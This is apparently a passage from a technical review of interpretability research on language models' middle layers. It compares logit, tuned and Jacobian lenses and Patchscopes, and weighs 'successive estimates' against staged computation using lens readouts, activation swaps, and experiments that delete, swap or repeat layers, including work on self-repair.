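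The pattern on text doesn't depend on attention, since it also appears in recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of using attention over all earlier tokens. Both have residual connections. As in transformers, the tuned lens's perplexity fell with depth and was lower than the logit lens's at every layer. In Mamba, which uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, the tuned lens still decoded the earliest layers to the input token. These results don't answer Blaine's objection, because perplexity would also fall with depth in recurrent models if the objection were correct.

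### Patchscopes as a cross-check

Patchscopes uses the model itself as the decoder instead of a trained map. It inserts a middle-layer vector into a second run of the model, on a prompt that leads the model to put the vector's content into words. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to check the logit lens on 8,864 steps of written reasoning from three models. They tested whether each method found the correct final answer at each step.

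The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the answer. The logit lens alone found it on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning it misses answers but rarely produces false positives. The 0.0% is weak support for this, because a lens that never found the answer would also score 0.0%.

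The final-layer figure is more revealing, because there the logit lens is just the network's prediction of the next token. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, that is usually another word of the reasoning. Patchscopes found the answer on almost 24% of steps where that prediction didn't contain it. Either the stream held the answer when the network wasn't about to output it, or the second run computed the answer from what the stream contained. The second explanation is more likely for Patchscopes than for the tuned lens, because the Patchscopes decoder has many nonlinear layers.

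Li and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on 30 problems and found that it agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four tests. This agreement is inconclusive, because 30 problems are very little data for training maps with millions of entries, and the maps may have stayed close to their starting values. In addition, two decoders that both rarely produce the answer will agree almost all the time.

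### What a control would look like

Testing a decoder requires a control that measures how much of the output comes from the decoder itself. Belrose and colleagues included one when they used the logit lens and the tuned lens to decode a small Pythia model's weights instead of its residual stream. They scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were to one another. For one set of attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.116 on the real weights and 0.070 on randomly shuffled ones, while the tuned lens scored 0.167 and 0.116. The tuned lens therefore scored as high on shuffled weights as the logit lens did on real ones, so comparing only the scores on real weights would overstate its advantage.

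For middle-layer predictions, the equivalent would be to train an identical decoder to predict the real network's final distribution from vectors that contain the input but little of the network's processing. These could be the embeddings of the last few tokens, or the stream of a copy of the network with random weights in its early layers. Only the real layer's improvement over this baseline could be attributed to the network's processing. The baseline might be too low, though, because random layers can scramble information that a trained layer would simply pass along.

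A stricter control would keep the real stream but change the decoder's target. On prompts of the form (x + y) * 2, one decoder would learn to give the network's answer and another to give the answer to (x + y) * 3, which the prompt doesn't require. Suppose x + y is 21. If both decoders do equally well at layer 10, the first decoder's output of 42 is no evidence that the network has computed 42 by then. Both should improve once the network has computed 21, because each answer is then one multiplication away, but only the first should improve when the network doubles it.

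## Middle layers that hold steps of a computation

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify the state as Texas and then look up its capital, Austin. A middle layer can hold the intermediate result, Texas, without containing any guess at the answer. Two-step questions like this are useful because the linking entity appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) and *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) argue that models do resolve such questions internally.

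Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, who built the viewer *MicroLens*, asked Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers, 46 questions about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. It answered 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the others correctly. Most of its errors gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. When it answered a U.S. question correctly, the state usually became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the capital, with medians of 23 and 27. For cities elsewhere, the capital was readable at least as early as the country in 77% of cases. The model had probably memorised those capitals together with the cities and skipped the step of identifying the country.

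When "Texas" is followed by "Austin" at the last token, "Texas" could also be a wrong guess that later layers correct. Swapping the state at the last token almost never produces the new state's capital, unlike swapping it at the position of "Dallas". With "California" swapped in, the model output "California" instead of "Sacramento". So "Texas" is an intermediate step toward the answer at the city's position, but at the last token it behaves more like a competing answer. This fits the halfway errors, and the successive-estimates reading may well be right about the last token.

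The logit lens would have missed most of this, because at the city's position it revealed the state only from a median layer of 22, while a newer method, the Jacobian lens, revealed it from layer 7.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They build it in three steps:

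1. Take the residual stream at layer l and position t, and work out how a tiny change in each of its coordinates would change each coordinate of the last layer's stream, at the same position or a later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average this matrix over all starting positions, all present and later target positions, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, J(l).
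3. Multiply the stream by J(l) and apply the network's own output step.

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = W · Norm(J(l) h(l)).

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The procedure doesn't train the lens to match the network's output. Each prompt requires one backward pass per dimension of the stream. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens computed from as few as ten prompts beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

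A word ranks high in the readout if the vector tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model more likely to produce that word now or later, so the readout is not an estimate of the next token. In a 128-token prompt, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions have the target at the starting position, although each of these probably counts for more than a typical pair with a later target. The later positions still matter a great deal. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, versions of the lens restricted to the present position only mildly outperform the logit lens on the quantitative tests.

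The Jacobian lens also differs from a decoder trained to match the final output. Suppose a middle layer writes "spider" with strength x, which is 2 on prompts about spiders and 0 on all others. A later layer adds "8" with strength 2 whenever x is above 1. A trained decoder can learn that the strength of "8" equals x, so it will show "8" before the network has computed it. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change. Moving x from 2 to 2.01 strengthens "spider" but doesn't change the strength of "8", so the Jacobian lens shows only "spider". The review similarly explains that such a small change doesn't set off further processing.

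This protection is incomplete. If the later layer added "8" in direct proportion to x on every prompt, the Jacobian lens would show "8" early too. Averaging helps if the model uses "spider" in many different ways. For example, if only one prompt in a hundred needs the number of legs, the average effect of "spider" on "8" is a hundredth of its effect on that prompt.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model correctly completes with 49. Through the first third of the network, 21, 42 and 49 are all absent from the top of the readout at the last token. The three numbers then rise together and separate about 71% of the way through the network, in the order they occur in the calculation.

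To check this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues edited the values directly. To replace 21 with another number v, they took the average stream on prompts where the first sum was v, subtracted the average on prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to the stream at one layer. They then measured whether the edit shifted the model's output towards the answer that v implies.

| Value | When it tops the readout | Where editing it changes the answer |
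|---|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

Replacing 21 with another number in the middle layers changed the answer to whatever followed from the new number. This suggests that 21 was a step in the computation, because if it were only a wrong estimate of 49, later layers should have corrected the new number too. Editing 21 in earlier or later layers had no effect, presumably because the network had already used it by the later layers.

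A test on Sonnet 4.5 showed the same thing using a single number, 63. When 63 replaced 42, the model's answer moved towards 70, which is 63 + 7. When 63 replaced 21, the answer moved towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the edit had only pushed a number towards the output, both replacements would have had the same effect. The word "doubled" was also readable, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

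The lens shows only part of this calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had essentially no effect, although the model must use both to get 21. The first addition therefore seems to happen in a form that the lens doesn't capture. Swapping the 7 made the implied answer more likely but didn't make it the model's top prediction.

### Swapping one sub-result for another

These swaps use the directions that the lens assigns to each vocabulary token in the stream. At each layer, a token's direction is its row of the matrix W · J(l). To swap two tokens, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction the stream contains and exchange the two amounts. The part of the stream at right angles to both directions stays the same. They usually do this at every token position, over a range of layers.

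On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" is readable in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step prompts, each time choosing a random replacement of the same kind. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

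The swap might work only because the direction for "spider" already contains a little of the direction for "8", so that replacing it with "ant" also adds a little of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the effects of swapping the sub-result and swapping the answer at different depths. If the sub-result swap worked only by partly swapping the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The sub-result swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

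The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to repeat this in Qwen 3.6 27B but found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the linking entity. The reviewer attributes this to easy questions, with pairs such as France and Paris. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a "capital city" direction, a model can work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, without any intermediate step. This is plausible, and Gemma's results for cities outside the United States also suggest a shortcut. But under this explanation, the Qwen result doesn't support a two-step process in that model.

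A sub-result should also be usable in more than one calculation. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, replacing "France" with another country, on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They ran similar tests with months, animals and number words. The answer implied by the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. Failures were more common when the original word was only weakly present before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers in some other format, or the directions for number words don't match the ones it uses.

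Middle layers sometimes hold an estimate of a word further ahead in the output than the next one. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." The model had used its estimate of the last word to choose an earlier one, since replacing "fight" with "light" changed "coming" to "morning" and the line ended in "morning light".

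### English words in other languages

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used lens readouts to argue that multilingual models pass through something like English before they produce another language. An English word in a middle layer could be an early estimate of the answer in the wrong language. It could also be an intermediate result, a meaning that later layers convert into words in the output language.

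When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" and "bigger" there with "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". The later layers had translated the replacement instead of correcting it back to "big", as one would expect if the English word were an intermediate result.

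The English label is weaker evidence. The review points out that English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors, which would give them more extreme scores and put them at the top of any list more often. The vectors for an English word and its Chinese counterpart may also be similar, in which case the swap could have acted partly on the Chinese word directly.

### Three ranges of depth

The Jacobian lens is useful only in part of the network, which Gurnee and colleagues place between about 38% and 92% of depth in Sonnet 4.5. They also measured how often the lens's top tokens included the model's next-token prediction.

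| Depth | What the lens mostly shows | Agreement with the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 38% | Noise | Near zero |
| About 38% to 92% | Sub-results, topics and plans | Rises slowly |
| Above about 92% | The next token | Rises steeply |

In the middle layers, the readout's top word often stays the same across several neighbouring positions, which would be odd if these were next-token guesses. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as depth increased, and then in the last layers to "edly", the end of the word. Neither number appeared in the model's output. The middle layers held the steps of a calculation unrelated to the token the model was about to write.

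The boundary at 38% might be an artefact, since the lens may fail to read earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured how close the stream was to what each country alone would produce. In early layers, the stream's position between the two followed the proportions of the mixture. From around layer 38, it was close to one or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Something seems to change at that depth, but the test doesn't rule out sub-results in earlier layers.

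The boundaries also vary between models. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the lens could already decode "Texas" about 20% of the way through the layers. In Qwen, the reviewer found less tidy ranges, and the middle seemed to consist of two or three that overlapped.

### The same layers through three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six kinds of prompt whose sub-results they knew in advance. They scored each lens by how high it ranked the sub-result at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, but large on multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst overall and found almost none of the sub-results for word associations and rhymes.

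A two-step prompt asked for the colour of a planet. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" sometimes further down its list, below likely outputs. In the last few layers, all three lenses agreed on the next token.

When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the next token, the ranking reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So how smoothly the readouts approach the final distribution depends heavily on the decoder. A researcher who used only the tuned lens on the planet question would conclude that the model had settled on "red" early and kept it.

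The comparison may also help explain why Gupta and colleagues found common words in the first layers with a tuned lens. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely in its added constant, which is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. At least in the model they tested, the tuned lens's advantage in early layers came from a default prediction stored in the decoder.

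All six kinds of prompt were chosen to contain a sub-result, so the scores don't show how common sub-results are in ordinary text. On two-step questions, removing the sub-result's direction changed the model's final distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from either of the other lenses.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

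When a model reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by swapping "Spanish" for "French" during different tasks. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

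Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all these tasks. A lens would therefore not have indicated that the model used the name for some tasks and not for others. The model evidently relies on information about the language in some other form to write Spanish.

When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at roughly the right width, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and an edit that would have turned any number in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues instead asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The same edit changed the answer to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered F for "forty-six", and the edit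 changed this to S. The results were similar across eleven passages.

These cases suggest that a general-purpose sub-result becomes readable when a task needs it, while routine processing can use the same information in another form. To test this more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position over a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but was essentially unaffected on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because it could then store sub-results in the text.

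Removing these directions changed the next token much less at most positions in ordinary text than it did on two-step questions. Much of everyday prediction therefore seems not to need the intermediate results the lens finds. This prediction could still work by refining an estimate, but these experiments provide little evidence either way.

The direction for a word can also play different roles at different depths. In one test, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing it in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model seems to use the direction in the earlier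 layers to work out what not to say, while in the later layers the direction behaves like a candidate for the output.

### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that have their own token. It shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", so a reader has to recognise the word from a fragment. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by averaging the stream just before a chosen word across many passages and using the average as that word's direction. This found longer words reliably, but in early layers it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

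The Jacobian lens can also miss single-token words. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu gave Gemma prompts that asked for opposites and French translations. Copying the whole vector at the word's position from another prompt changed the answer 80–88% of the time, so the vector did contain the information. But Jacobian-lens swaps at the same position almost never worked, and the lens ranked most of these words poorly until the middle of the network. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu attribute this to the lens's averaging, which keeps the effects a word has in every context. A country's name has fairly consistent effects, while the effects of a word like "flat" depend on its meaning in the sentence.

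Another concern is that the lens describes little of the stream. Its strongest directions, typically about 25 at a time, never account for more than 10% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues reply that this small part has most of the effect on the model's answers in the tasks they studied. On 90 two-step prompts, they found a direction for each linking entity without using the lens and split it in two. The part that the lens could read held roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance, and swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the readable part from changing in response. This is good evidence for their claim about linking entities, but the rest of the stream's variance could still include an estimate of the output in a format that the lens doesn't read.

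Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, raise a more basic problem. An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and in four open language models the average did differ visibly from the Jacobians of individual prompts. To see what survives the averaging, they split the strength of a direction v in the lens into three factors:

strength of J(l)v = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v).

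Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the last layer. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how steady the effect is across later positions and how similar it is across contexts. A direction with an average effect of 2 that scores 1 for steadiness and 0.1 for similarity has a strength of 0.2. A direction with an average effect of 0.5 that scores 0.9 on both has a strength of about 0.4, so it is about twice as prominent in the lens despite having a quarter of the effect.

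None of the three factors involves variance, so a direction can be prominent in the lens while explaining almost none of the stream's variation. This makes the 10% figure less surprising and suggests another explanation for the line-length result. A running count of characters changes with every token, and if its effects change as well, the averaging will tend to hide it. The count might then be an ordinary sub-result that the lens misses.

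Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers trained to predict signals from three hidden variables. When they varied one factor at a time, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. They haven't yet shown that the three factors predict which concepts the lens finds in a language model. They also propose a variant of the lens that picks out fast-changing effects, which might help with cases like the character count.

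The Jacobian lens may also work less well in small models. In GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters, it was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's own next token, at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and 22 of 23 in the larger. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the Jacobian lens also did worst on next-token prediction in Anthropic's comparison. But it was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where one would expect it to have an advantage. Neither test measured how well the lens finds sub-results, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models.

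Qwen 3.6 27B is a fairer test because it is large enough to do several steps at once. The reviewer accepts the main claim, that models store intermediate values in a form the lens can partly read, and reports replicating the experiments on multilingual prompts and typing errors. The arithmetic and rhyming experiments did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. The evidence for the clearest example of staged computation, the sequence 21, 42 and 49, therefore still comes from experiments on Anthropic's models.

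## Removing, swapping and repeating layers

Every layer of a residual network takes in and returns a vector of the same length, so a researcher can delete a layer from a trained language model, swap two layers or repeat one, and the model will still produce an output. The damage depends on what the other layers used from the changed one, so researchers can use these changes to test the two readings without a lens.

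### What each reading predicts

The 20 refining blocks used earlier to illustrate path expansions each remove a tenth of the remaining error, so 12% of the original error is left at the end. This example predicts that deleting any five blocks, adjacent or scattered, would leave 21%. Swapping two blocks would change nothing, and running five of them a second time would lower the error to 7%.

If layers work in stages, one layer might compute the sum in (4 + 17) * 2 and a later layer might double it. Deleting the adding layer would leave no sum to double. Swapping the two would make the doubling layer run before there is a sum, so the answer would be 21. Running the doubling layer twice would give 84.

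| Operation | Successive estimates | Staged computation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer | Slight damage, which later layers partly make good | Severe damage if no other layer does the same work |
| Delete several layers | Damage grows smoothly with the number deleted, wherever they are | Severe damage once a whole stage is missing |
| Swap neighbours | Little change | Severe damage if one uses the other's result |
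| Repeat a block | A better answer | A worse answer |

If each stage consists of several layers that do similar work, the staged reading also predicts that deleting or swapping single layers within a stage will do little damage. Deleting several layers and repeating a block are therefore more informative tests.

### Deleting one layer

Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Lad and colleagues ran a larger experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of varied text. They either skipped each layer in turn or swapped it with the next one, then compared the output with that of the intact model. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy without retraining, and changes to the middle layers did the least harm.

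Deleting the first layer ruined every model, which shows that no other layer can do its work. The models spread probability almost evenly over many tokens instead of getting stuck on one. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, converting each token's vector into the format that the rest of the network uses. Without it, every later layer receives a kind of vector it was not trained on.

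The damage in the middle may be mild simply because the residual stream grows. Each half-layer takes in a normalized copy of the stream, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the stream. Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream. Before layer n, the stream has length √n, so the update is half the length of the stream at layer 4 but only an eighth at layer 64. After 80 layers the stream has length 9, and removing any one update turns it by only about 6 degrees, if we ignore the effects on other layers. Deleting one layer would do little direct damage in such a network, whatever its layers compute.

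Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, doesn't fit this simple picture. Csordás and colleagues measured it on ten multi-step school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Through the first half of the network, its updates stay about the same size relative to the stream, so training must have made them grow with depth. Around the middle, their relative size drops sharply, especially for attention, and it rises again only in the last few layers. Weight decay may explain why the updates stop keeping up with the stream, since it penalizes the large weights they would need. Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow this pattern, and its late layers contribute more than its early ones.

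Csordás and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream changes sign at about the depth where Llama's updates shrink. It is briefly positive near the start, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests that layers are erasing features. In the second half it is positive, so layers are strengthening what the stream already contains.

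The optimal refining step of Greff and colleagues removes part of the old estimate's error, so the product of its update and the old estimate is negative on average. The positive cosine instead fits a layer that makes an existing prediction more confident, which could lower the loss without correcting the prediction. The sign is only a rough guide, however, because the stream contains much besides a prediction and one update can erase some features while writing others.

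### Whether later layers respond

A layer that corrects an estimate has to respond when an earlier contribution goes missing. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer, running the rest of the model, and measuring the change in each later layer's update:

change at layer l = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖,

where u(l) is the ordinary update and u′(l) the update after the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that they wouldn't miss layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a good deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the output about as much.

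Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the output distribution through important but mostly independent computations. This supports claims 2 and 3, that the readout approaches the final distribution and that updates lower the loss. But the independence is evidence against claim 5, because a layer can't correct earlier layers' additions if its computation doesn't depend on them. The second half looks more like a set of layers that each add evidence independently.

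Weak correction would be hard to see in this test, though. In the stack of 20 refining blocks, skipping one leaves every later block with 11% more error to work on, so each later update grows by 11%. That increase would be barely visible on the 0-to-1 scale that Csordás and colleagues use.

They also skipped layers only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects after that position. Attention lets later tokens use what layers wrote at earlier ones, so skipping a layer should affect later tokens if they use its sub-results. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. In this model, the sub-results that later tokens need seem to come mostly from the first half. The logit lens also starts to approach the final distribution about halfway through the network.

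Some layers depend strongly on particular earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer. This had little effect for most pairs of layers but a large effect for a few, and the layers in those pairs weren't always close together. A mechanism with separate steps would produce such isolated dependencies, unlike a uniform series of refinements.

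If models build answers step by step through their layers, harder problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues summarized this use in a depth score,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on the computation at later positions. They computed it for maths problems of increasing difficulty and for questions with an increasing number of linked facts, using 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty. In a related test, they erased one input token's vector at one layer by replacing it with an average vector. In arithmetic problems, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and numbers needed for later steps did not stay important any longer than the rest. They conclude that the models don't solve sub-problems and combine the results.

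These results don't necessarily contradict the sequence 21, 42 and 49 that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.5, because the depth score and the erasure test mostly detect information that moves between positions, while Claude's three numbers appeared one after another at the last token. If a model gathered all the inputs there by the middle of the network and then calculated in steps, erasing the original tokens after that point would change nothing. The weak effects of second-half layers on one another are better evidence against stepwise calculation in Llama, but not in Claude. The architecture also allows stepwise calculation, since small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used later layers for later steps.

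### Self-repair

Deletion can also look harmless because the remaining components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues described this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where they ablated whole layers while a model completed factual statements. Later components changed their behaviour in ways that partly restored the answer. Rushing and Nanda, who call this self-repair, looked for it in ordinary text by ablating single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They define

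self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

In several model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. Self-repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found the noise just as noticeable when they removed single heads, although they had expected the noise in McGrath and colleagues' results to come from removing entire layers.

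Some of this repair requires no response from any other component. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Yet such heads also showed self-repair. With S for the normalization's divisor before ablation and S′ for the divisor afterwards,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

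Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which makes S′ smaller than S and scales up everything that remains. If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30. Losing a direct effect of 0.5 subtracts 0.51 after rescaling, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The rescaling alone makes more than half of the head's effect appear repaired, without any recomputation elsewhere in the network.

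Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this average, and they treat it as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Normalization can't explain why the top token stays the same when a layer is deleted, because rescaling all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their order.

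Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a token's logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. A few neurons in the last MLP account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. However, Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons responsible differed between prompts in the smaller Pythia model they checked.

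In anti-erasure, the later component opposes the earlier one, as in the refining stack. This is some evidence for claim 5, and path-length measurements don't provide it because they leave out the sign. But the later neurons opposed a contribution to the correct token, so on these tokens they weren't removing an error. They may be limiting the model's confidence, which would help on average even if it hurts when the prediction is right.

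Rushing and Nanda connect self-repair with successive estimates mainly because self-repair could result from several heads being able to do the same job. On this account, a later head does the job only if no earlier head has done it, so removing the earlier head causes the later one to take over. Their best example comes from a task in which the model must repeat a name from earlier in a sentence. "Name mover" heads normally copy the name, and "backup" heads in later layers copy it when the name movers are ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers usually receive, the backup heads started copying names too.

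Rushing and Nanda also multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the stream that the same head was about to read. One head in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 then contributed less to the correct token. This is close to a direct test of claim 5, since the head does less when the stream already contains its result. But other heads contributed more, which would make a mistaken estimate worse. They also report, from informal observation, that some heads for basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

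The single-layer results therefore rule out a staged reading in which every middle layer is indispensable. They are compatible with successive estimates, and self-repair shows that some components behave as successive estimation requires. But if each stage consisted of several similar layers, the network would withstand the loss of one layer just as well.

### Swapping neighbours

Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting one. They take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations can run in either order. A short calculation shows that small updates would give the same ranking. To second order, running layer 1 and then layer 2 changes the stream by

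F₁ + F₂ + F₂′F₁,

where F₂′F₁ is layer 2's response to what layer 1 added. The reverse order gives F₂ + F₁ + F₁′F₂. A swap therefore changes only the small interaction terms, while deleting layer 1 also removes F₁ itself. If the updates are small enough, swapping does less damage than deletion even when one layer makes some use of the other's result.

Swaps involving the first layer were as catastrophic as deleting it. Swapping the last two layers also ruined some models but left GPT-2's predictions largely intact. In between, Lad and colleagues found groups of neighbouring layers with similar representations, which led them to propose the four stages described in the opening section. The table names each stage and gives the main evidence for it.

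| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins word pieces into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the context | Classifiers find word meanings most easily here |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes candidates and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens become common |

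In the second layer of Pythia 2.8B, one attention head attends from the last piece of a four-piece word to the first. Neurons that promote tokens appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. After that point, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. In some Pythia models, the last layers make the distribution less certain, so "sharpening" doesn't always describe what they do.

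The two readings fit different parts of this scheme. Prediction ensembling and residual sharpening both act on candidate tokens, as successive estimates would, while the earlier stages prepare information the model can use to make a prediction. The evidence for the scheme is mainly averages over many tokens, which can show gradual changes in emphasis but not that any stage needs the output of the one before.

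Deeper models seem to spread the same sequence of computations over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from the residual stream at each layer of the 1.5B version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. If a larger model uses more layers for each part of the work, neighbouring layers will be easy to swap whether that part is refinement or a stage of computation. Successful swaps of neighbouring layers therefore rule out only the idea that each middle layer needs the output of the layer just before it.

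### Deleting several layers

Early work on deleting many layers made deep layers seem dispensable. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues also found models robust to similar changes on most tasks, though maths was an exception in both studies.

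Multiple-choice exams can miss a lot of damage because the model only has to rank the right option above a few others. Writing out a solution takes many tokens, and one wrong number can spoil everything after it. If damage to the model causes a fatal error in 1% of tokens, only 37% of 100-token solutions will have no fatal errors, yet average measures such as perplexity would barely change. If the second half of the network mainly adjusts probabilities, deleting some of it could leave the ranking of four options intact while making generated text unreliable.

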